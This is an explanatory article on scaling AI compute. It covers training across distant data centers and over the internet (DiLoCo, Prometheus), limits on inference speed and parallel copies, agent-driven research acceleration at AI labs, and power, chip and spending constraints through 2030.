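Google has already used data parallelism to divide the training of a leading model, Gemini 2.5, among groups of its TPUs in nearby buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 chips, probably in two to four buildings, and drew 20 to 200 megawatts. A single modern site could supply that much power, so the run shows that the method works in production but provides little evidence about training over long distances.

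In May 2025, Nvidia tested a much longer connection by training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart. The 16-bit gradients of such a model total 5.4 terabits, about 1/200 of the data in Epoch AI's scenario. The test therefore supports the claim about distance better than the claim about bandwidth.

Microsoft has announced a network that would connect its large AI data centers, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so it can train models across several regions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the useful output of the Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In 100 days, that site alone could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4's training run. Microsoft would need about 19 such sites to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time, so the scenario with 23 sites resembles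 a network of today's largest data centers.

| Project | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | Trained a released model |
| Meta's fault-tolerance test | Four buildings | Tested on 98,304 H100s |
| Nvidia's two data centers | 1,000 km | Tested with a 340-billion-parameter model |
| Meta's Prometheus | Six campuses, up to about 80 km apart | In use for training, still growing |
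| Microsoft's Fairwater network | Several regions | Announced as a training network |
| Later Meta clusters | Up to 2,000 km | Planned |
| Epoch AI's scenario | Ring of 4,800 km | Calculated |

### The network of Prometheus

Meta had already run out of room in single buildings before it built Prometheus. According to Converge Digest, the company emptied five neighbouring data centers, dug trenches for fibre and quadrupled the network capacity to make one cluster of 129,000 H100s.

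Prometheus covers a larger area. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, count 27 data centers on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 km of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Hardwareluxx puts some buildings more than 100 km apart, possibly because it measures along the fibre, which rarely runs in a straight line. According to Lee and colleagues, the cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, in ordinary data centers, buildings designed for AI and structures that Meta can put up quickly.

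Each building has its own network, and another layer of switches joins these networks together. Meta gives the capacity between two regions of this layer as 16 to 48 petabits per second, three to eight times that of the links Epoch AI imagined. Meta therefore already designs for the link capacity that was the most surprising number in Epoch AI's scenario, although over much shorter distances.

The network between buildings is still much slower than the one inside them. Meta says a building's machines can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links to the joining layer can carry. Kan and colleagues put the capacity of the central hub between campuses at about 22 petabits per second. If the cluster reaches the planned million GPUs, that leaves about 22 gigabits per second for each, compared with 800 gigabits within a building. Hardwareluxx reports that Meta's training software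 keeps the most urgent traffic inside the buildings. Long links also need switches with large memories. When a switch is running out of room, it signals the sender to pause, but it still has to store the data already in the fibre and any sent before the signal arrives.

Kan and colleagues write that pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, can run synchronously within one region, while reinforcement learning can spread over greater distances. They attribute this to delay, since a message takes 1 to 10 microseconds inside a region but at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 km away.

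This explanation is convincing for tensor and expert parallelism but not for data parallelism. The gradients of a model with 10 trillion parameters amount to 160 terabits, which a 16-petabit-per-second link can carry in 10 milliseconds. Even with another half a millisecond for the distance, the exchange would take a tiny share of a 20-second step like those in Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs. Physics therefore doesn't prevent Meta from pretraining one model on all six campuses. The company may have other reasons to stay within one region, such as the risk of failures or the simpler software.

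The Muse models are evidence that Prometheus works as a training cluster, but not that a single pretraining run has used all of its campuses. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta wants to join regions hundreds of kilometres apart, and Kan and colleagues expect distances of up to 2,000 km in later clusters.

### DiLoCo and fewer exchanges

A developer without private fibre has much less bandwidth. In one second, an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second can transmit the gradients of a model with only about 560 million parameters. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, a method that reduces the traffic by having each site take many training steps alone before the sites merge their changes.

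Suppose two sites start with the same value of a parameter, 1.00, and each takes 100 steps on its own data. Site A ends at 1.30 and site B at 1.10. The average of their changes, 0.30 and 0.10, is 0.20, so in the simplest version of the method both sites start the next round at 1.20. Each site sends one number per parameter for the whole round, instead of one after each of the 100 steps.

DiLoCo's result differs from that of ordinary data parallelism, in which both sites calculate every gradient from the same parameters. In DiLoCo, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and part of what one site learns may conflict with what the other learns. Douillard and colleagues found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In Epoch AI's scenario, this would reduce the bandwidth each link needs from 6 petabits to 12 terabits per second.

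The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites measurements by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss follows a power law, the factor for N sites is

compute penalty = N^0.195

| Sites | Compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 23 | 1.8 times |
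| 1,000 | 3.8 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Only the value for eight sites was measured. The others are extrapolated from it, and Epoch AI calls its own figure for 10,000 sites naive. Still, the table suggests why a company with billions to spend would rather lay fibre. With DiLoCo, the 23 sites would achieve about as much as a synchronous cluster of 5.4 gigawatts, so the company would lose the output of 4.6 gigawatts to save at most a few billion dollars on the network.

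Google DeepMind and Meta have both researched this kind of training. Epoch AI suggests that it appeals to large companies partly because it lets them keep using older hardware and tolerate failures.

Developers can also send less data in each exchange. Rounding the changes from 32 bits to 8 or 4 cuts the traffic to a quarter or an eighth. Developers can also have each machine send only the largest changes or a random selection, store the rest, and add them to the next change. If a parameter should rise by 0.3 and later by another 0.4, a machine that skips the first change can send 0.7 the second time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version by Douillard and colleagues, exchanges different groups of parameters in turn while training continues, so the machines spend less time waiting.

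All these methods require every site to hold the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the layers, so it can use consumer GPUs with little memory. Pipeline parallelism becomes more practical as models grow, because arithmetic grows faster than traffic. Doubling a layer's width doubles the activations sent between sites but quadruples the parameters in its matrices. The company Pluralis Research also compresses the activations up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters in this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

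### Training over the ordinary internet

Without such methods, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. At a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take eight days.

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The machines took 100 training steps between exchanges and sent their changes as 8-bit numbers. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes on the exchange, or 16 percent of the total time. INTELLECT-1 scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained around the same time with a similar amount of compute. This suggests DiLoCo did little damage to the model's capabilities, but it is only one comparison, and Qwen2.5-Coder was built for programming.

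In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's training run used almost 1,000 times as much compute as even the upper figure. Covenant AI was attempting a larger run at the time, training a model with 72 billion parameters on a network called Templar. The network achieved about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a 300th of the output of Microsoft's site in Atlanta.

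According to Epoch AI, the developers of INTELLECT-1 could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections if they had used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of the changes. Doing most of the exchange while the machines were computing would have doubled the size again. A model 16 times as large, trained on 16 times as much data, would need 256 times the compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of what xAI used for Grok 4, and nobody has yet combined all these methods at that scale. Machines that differ in speed, drop out without warning or belong to strangers create further problems, which Epoch AI considers solvable.

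Training runs over the internet started small but have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold per year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after about five and a half years, in 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because the networks would have to attract far more hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network offers a more optimistic comparison, with equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site of about a gigawatt that could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin machines can't train models because they perform only one kind of calculation, so the comparison shows how much people will invest in a shared network that pays them, not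 how much hardware is available for training.

There is a lot of idle AI hardware. At the end of 2025, the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data center held less than 2 percent of them. Most of the rest belongs to companies that have their own uses for it or can rent it out. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their training runs could keep growing at the present rate for another three to six years. It doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

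Even a network with as much hardware as a frontier developer would get less training out of it. If the penalty for 10,000 participants is sixfold, matching Grok 4 would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is all the compute that Epoch AI's Bitcoin-sized investment would produce in 100 days. Internet training could matter more for regulation than for the largest models. Some proposed rules rely on governments finding training runs in large data centers, so they would miss any model small enough to train over the internet.

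## More copies or a faster copy

After training, a developer can use extra machines to run more copies of the model or to make a single copy generate text faster. The copies don't exchange data, so their number grows in proportion to the hardware, but the speed of one copy stops rising after at most a few hundred accelerators.

### How many copies one site can run

A language model normally needs one forward pass for each token it writes, and in every pass the accelerators must read the parameters from memory. One reading can serve many streams of text. An H100 can perform about 300 multiply-adds on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. Each stream needs one multiply-add for every one-byte parameter, so with about 300 streams, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With fewer streams, adding another takes little extra time. The so-called copies of a model are therefore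 mostly streams that share one stored set of parameters.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the best trade-off between speed and cost for several models. In one efficient arrangement, 54 H100s run 247 streams of DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens per second each. Epoch AI put the largest data centers at the end of 2025, such as Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Treated as 300,000 H100s, such a site could sustain

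300,000 ÷ 54 × 247 ≈ 1.4 million streams.

The same site could run many more streams if each were slower. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, generated about 14,800 tokens per second in total, or roughly 21 per stream. That is about 88 streams per GPU, not counting the separate machines that process users' prompts. At the other extreme, Erdil's model gives a maximum of 215 tokens per second when 14 H100s serve a single stream.

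| DeepSeek-V3 on 300,000 GPUs | Tokens per second per stream | Streams | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported rate | 21 | 26 million | 555 million |
| Erdil's efficient arrangement | 116 | 1.4 million | 159 million |
| Erdil's maximum speed | 215 | 21,000 | 4.6 million |

Making each stream ten times as fast reduces the number of streams by a factor of more than 1,000, partly because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. A single stream uses only about a twentieth of the parameters for each token, but 247 streams use different experts and together need almost all the parameters.

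Long texts also reduce the number of streams. To avoid repeating calculations, the accelerators keep intermediate results in memory for every earlier token in a stream. These take up about 60 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 360 for Mistral Large 2, an older dense model. A stream with 100,000 tokens of history needs about 6 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for Mistral Large 2. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it could hold at most 13 such streams of DeepSeek-V3 even if the parameters took up no space.

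AI companies already run many copies at once. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. An agent is a copy of a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task. Mint adds in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that the figure covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

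If these agents ran on a model like DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens per second, they would need only about 6,600 H100s, or 2 percent of the site in the example. Anthropic's models are probably larger and its agents probably have long histories, so the real number may be much higher. But agents often wait for a program to finish, which would lower the number. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds per agent if both figures cover the same agents.

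### Two floors on the time per token

A copy of a model can't start generating a token until it has generated the previous one, so the time per token limits how fast it can work through a problem. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of reasoning with 10 million tokens takes about 28 hours. A second copy doesn't shorten that time unless the problem can be divided between the two.

Reading the active parameters sets one floor:

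reading time = size of active parameters ÷ (number of accelerators × memory bandwidth)

A model with 100 billion active 8-bit parameters has to read 100 gigabytes per token, which would take a single H100 about 30 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism spreads the reading over many accelerators, so a developer can reduce this minimum time by adding more of them.

But the accelerators then have to combine their results in every layer before the next one can start. This sets the other floor:

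exchange time = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange

If a model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer and 5 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges take 1 millisecond per token. The model therefore can't generate more than 1,000 tokens per second this way, however large the cluster is.

| H100s | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.7 ms | 1 ms | 210 |
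| 64 | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 680 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 ms | 1 ms | 970 |

The table is too favourable to large groups, because an exchange takes longer when more accelerators take part. Erdil first works this out with a simplified model. It splits every matrix along both sides, which takes four exchanges per layer, and each exchange involves about √N of the N accelerators. If the data travels twice around a ring and each hop takes *t*, an exchange takes 2(√N − 1)*t*. Setting the derivative of the total time to zero gives the fastest group size:

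N = (reading time on one accelerator ÷ (layers × exchanges per layer × *t*))^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and one H100 would take 42 milliseconds to read its 16-bit parameters. If each hop between GPUs takes 1 microsecond, the model runs fastest on 26 GPUs, and adding more slows it down.

| Model on H100s | Fastest group | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
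| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (architecture as reported by outside analysts) | 173 | 56 |

Other arrangements are faster than a ring in large groups, but the simplified model also leaves out fixed delays. Erdil estimates these delays at 6.8 microseconds per exchange and 4 microseconds per matrix multiplication with Nvidia's standard software. They total 4.3 milliseconds for 100 layers with four exchanges and four matrix multiplications each, so the assumption of 5 microseconds and two exchanges describes a well-optimised system.

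The limits of the chip therefore matter again. For training or running more copies, developers can make up for a slow accelerator by buying several, but adding accelerators doesn't speed up a single copy that already runs on the ideal number. In a fuller version of the model, Erdil estimates the top speed of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit parameters at 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Nvidia released these accelerators between 2017 and 2022, so the speed rose only 45 percent in about five years.

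### Ways to make one copy faster

Speculative decoding lets a model write several tokens per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the accelerators read the parameters only once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token with one of its own. The acceptance rule is partly random, and it gives any text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

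If each drafted token has a probability *a* of acceptance, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

(1 − a^k) / (1 − a)

tokens per pass. With an acceptance rate of 80 percent and five drafted tokens, this is 3.4. If the large model takes 5 milliseconds per pass and the small one 0.5 milliseconds per token, a round takes 7.5 milliseconds, and the text appears 2.2 times as fast. Longer drafts can't raise the yield above five tokens per pass, because most of the later tokens are rejected.

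Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 80 percent, his model predicts that drafting doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at about the same cost.

Faster memory helps less than one might expect. In the simplified model, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to

(layers × exchanges per layer × *t*)^(2/3) × (size of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

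Doubling the memory bandwidth raises the top speed by only 26 percent, while halving the communication delay raises it by 59 percent. The American company Groq makes inference chips that store the parameters in on-chip memory and read them at up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. By the formula, this extra bandwidth should raise the top speed 2.9-fold. In 2024 data, Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest service running on Nvidia hardware.

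Wafer-scale hardware shortens both the reading and the exchanges. In May 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,038 tokens per second for a single user on eight Blackwell GPUs, with speculative decoding. It measured 2,522 tokens per second, or 0.4 milliseconds per token, on Cerebras's wafers. Maverick has 48 layers, so two 5-microsecond exchanges per layer would alone take 0.48 milliseconds, longer than the wafers took to produce a token. Messages that stay on one wafer are several times faster. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that runs on Cerebras's hardware, and gave its speed as more than 1,000 tokens per second.

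This speed takes a lot of silicon. Maverick's 400 billion parameters fill about ten wafers at 8 bits per parameter. A Groq chip of the generation Erdil describes holds only 230 megabytes, so storing DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3,000 of them.

Designers can also reduce the number of exchanges by changing the model. They can use fewer layers, or calculate attention alongside a layer's other matrices, which cuts the exchanges per layer from four to two. Engineers building a faster copy therefore work mainly on the chip, the short links around it and the shape of the model, and hardly at all on the size of the cluster.

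### Reinforcement learning on distant machines

Reinforcement learning combines training with a large amount of inference. In a typical method, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above average. The attempts don't depend on one another, so machines in different places can generate them.

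These machines need to send back little data. A 10,000-token attempt takes up about 40 kilobytes as text, while the 16-bit gradients of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes. But the machines have to download the updated parameters, which are as large as the gradients and take about nine minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets the machines keep working during the download with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind.

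Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed attempts over the internet. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model.

The share was so high partly because the system discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score, since they don't show what to improve. If the model makes eight attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, all of them fail 43 percent of the time. Discarding these groups means generating more attempts for each update, but this extra work is easy to spread across many chips.

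Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, used asynchronous reinforcement learning on a larger scale but in one location, so it supports using the method on larger models but does not test it over longer distances. Meta's plan to spread reinforcement learning across campuses farther apart than those it uses for pretraining relies on the same property.

The speed of a single copy still limits such a run. Suppose an attempt takes 2.8 hours, generating a million tokens at 100 tokens per second. If at most five updates may happen during an attempt, each update has to take at least 33 minutes on average, and a thousand updates take 23 days. More machines could run more attempts per update but could not shorten this time. Software can relax the limit by switching to the new parameters in the middle of an attempt.

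### What extra copies add

The simplest use of many copies is to let each try the same problem. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *q*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated attempts on a set of real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each, at least one was correct for 56 percent of the bugs.

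The formula would predict nearly 100 percent if all the bugs were equally hard, but the model fixes some easily and has almost no chance with others, so returns fall quickly once it has solved the easier ones. There also has to be a way to recognise the correct attempt. Software tests can do this for bugs, but for mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

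Copies can do better if they share what they learn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings to a common forum. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 total hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in a week.

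The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having nine of them. The comparison also used a single problem with a measurable score, which suits agents better than research where nobody can tell quickly whether an idea is good.

Economists have a standard way to describe the loss from duplicated effort. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate at which N researchers produce new ideas is proportional to

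N^λ

where λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 percent more, because some of them make the same discoveries or pursue the same dead ends. Nobody has measured λ precisely, least of all for AI agents. Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do because they tend to have the same ideas, but they can also share results faster.

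Making researchers faster avoids this loss. A group that thinks twice as fast produces in six months what it would have produced in a year, as long as its experiments also finish twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, making every researcher ten times as fast has the same effect as having 100 times as many researchers.

The table applies this to a site with a fixed number of GPUs, using the earlier figures for DeepSeek-V3. It compares speed × streams^λ for the three arrangements, scaled so that the middle one equals 1.

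| λ | 26 million streams at 21 tokens per second | 1.4 million at 116 | 21,000 at 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

The slow streams are best if λ is above about 0.6, and the middle arrangement is best if λ is between about 0.15 and 0.6. The maximum speed is best only below that range, because the last doubling of speed greatly reduces the number of streams. Duplicated effort is therefore a reason to prefer moderately fast copies, but seldom a reason to use the whole site for the fastest ones.

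### Can parallel researchers replace time?

AI companies are a test case, because they now use large numbers of agents to develop new models. People who expect agents to greatly speed up this work can point to a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead.

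Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agents also became more capable during the year, so the result combines the effects of better agents and more agents.

Sceptics can point to the gap between how much faster people work and how much faster models improve. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the pace of progress increased 1.9-fold. The two figures cover different periods, and people may overestimate their own productivity, but a gap is to be expected if other steps take up much of the time. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

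Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the overall effect of coding agents from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming each line was as useful as before, all of his economic models imply that the agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

How much a faster researcher speeds up progress is also disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly a 40-fold acceleration of labour and considers that figure far too high. Redwood guesses that a fivefold acceleration would be enough, and attributes an estimate of about eightfold to a model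 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If progress follows a power law, a tenfold acceleration of labour would speed it up 1.5-fold on Anthropic's estimate, 2.2-fold on the AI Futures figure and 2.7-fold on Redwood's.

All of these estimates concern faster labour. Extra copies would achieve less if they duplicate one another's work. Figures from OpenAI also suggest that an hour of an agent's work is still worth much less than an hour of a person's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's researchers used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a later survey in which the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Sixty people with agents would then be worth about as much as 100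 without them, so the agents add about 67 percent to each person's work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, they would add more than 300 percent.

The value of an agent's work may rise quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October.

The dispute depends largely on how much of AI research is spent waiting for experiments. Agents can write code and analyse results in parallel, but the experiments need accelerators too. OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments run. Every GPU that runs another agent is unavailable for an experiment. Agents could partly compensate by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones.

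Extra agents also can't directly shorten the time it takes to train the next model. If researchers spend 100 days preparing a model and the training run takes another 100, even an unlimited number of agents could at most double the pace, unless they find a way to shorten training.

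## Power, chips and money as limits on cluster size

More or better hardware can shorten a training run, while more agents can't do so directly. A developer needs chips, electricity and money to get that hardware. The supply of all three has so far kept up with the growth of clusters, but none can keep growing at the recent rate for long.

### More chips and better chips

Besides being the product of machines, speed, time and utilisation, the compute of a training run is also

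compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

where spending means the part of the hardware's cost that the run uses up. Because the quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on the power, chips and cost of about 500 clusters that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

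| Property of the leading clusters | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit performance | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 |

More chips and better chips contributed about equally to the growth in cluster performance, but the better chips also cost more. Cluster costs grew 1.9-fold a year while the number of chips per cluster grew 1.6-fold, so the cost per chip rose by almost 20 percent a year. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in performance and better performance per dollar for about 30 percent.

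These figures are estimates from public sources, and the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI clusters by performance. Still, they are roughly consistent with the recent growth of training compute. The performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew about threefold a year, counting shorter number formats, and training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these would increase training compute about 4.2 times a year.

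### When spending stops outgrowing the economy

xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had hardware worth about $7 billion in March 2025. If the cost of the leading cluster kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would reach $200 billion in 2030, and around 2040 a single cluster would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow before then.

Suppose that spending afterwards grows with the economy, at 3 percent a year, and that performance per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year. The leading cluster's performance would then double in a little over two years instead of nine months. Growth would again depend mainly on progress in chips, as it did before companies started building ever larger clusters. A developer could still connect any number of chips, but could buy more only as its budget grew or chips became cheaper.

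The total amount of hardware would slow down more gradually, because companies keep their old chips for several years. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then froze, the installed total would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. (This assumes that each dollar still buys 1.3 times as much every year and that nobody retires old chips.)

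### A forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if power or chips were the only limit.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

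After also considering the supply of training data and the latency limit, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including servers, network and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to grow about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

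Epoch AI estimated how much power one company could gather for a training run spread over several sites. It assumed that US data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company has a third of that and devotes 80 percent of its share to one run, the run gets about 8 gigawatts. Varying the growth rates and the starting capacity gives a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

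Pilz and colleagues reached a similar figure by extending their trends. They projected that the leading cluster of 2030 would have 2 million chips, draw 9 gigawatts, and cost $200 billion for hardware and about $90 billion for buildings. They thought that companies could obtain the chips and the money, but that so much power in one place would be hard to find.

Neither forecast requires compute to keep growing at the recent rate. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029. Threefold growth a year would be enough to reach that level by the end of 2030.

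### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers, and the table gives its estimates for the five largest. IT power is the power available to the computing hardware, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to that.

| Site | Main user | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
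| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft and OpenAI | 636 | 769,000 |

The order of the top two sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in early November, still put New Carlisle first and gave Colossus 2 only 946 megawatts. It notes that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

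Colossus 2 could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 15 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4. That is almost the lower end of the range that Epoch AI gave for a single campus in 2030. SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies, so a single training run probably gets much less compute.

The upper end of the range is still far away. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its research, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If it kept doubling at that rate from Colossus 2's present size, it would pass 4 gigawatts in spring 2028. But the largest site on the list of planned capacities, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is due to reach only about 2.3 gigawatts by then.

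Computing power has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 is close to that trend. If the trend continued, the largest site would have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Epoch AI expected at the time that the largest site on that date would be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, or about 30 percent less.

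This is weak evidence of a coming slowdown. Companies can build a large site in less than two years, so the list for 2028 is probably incomplete. But new projects have less and less time to catch up with the trend.

### What slows construction

Money is the most general constraint, because a company with enough of it can often get around the others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies were raising their spending by about 70 percent a year and planned a similar increase for 2026. If total spending grew at that rate, it would reach 10 percent of world output around 2031.

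Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, so construction increasingly depends on lenders and investors who expect AI revenue to keep rising. Even so, in August Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the next obstacle to the growth of frontier compute.

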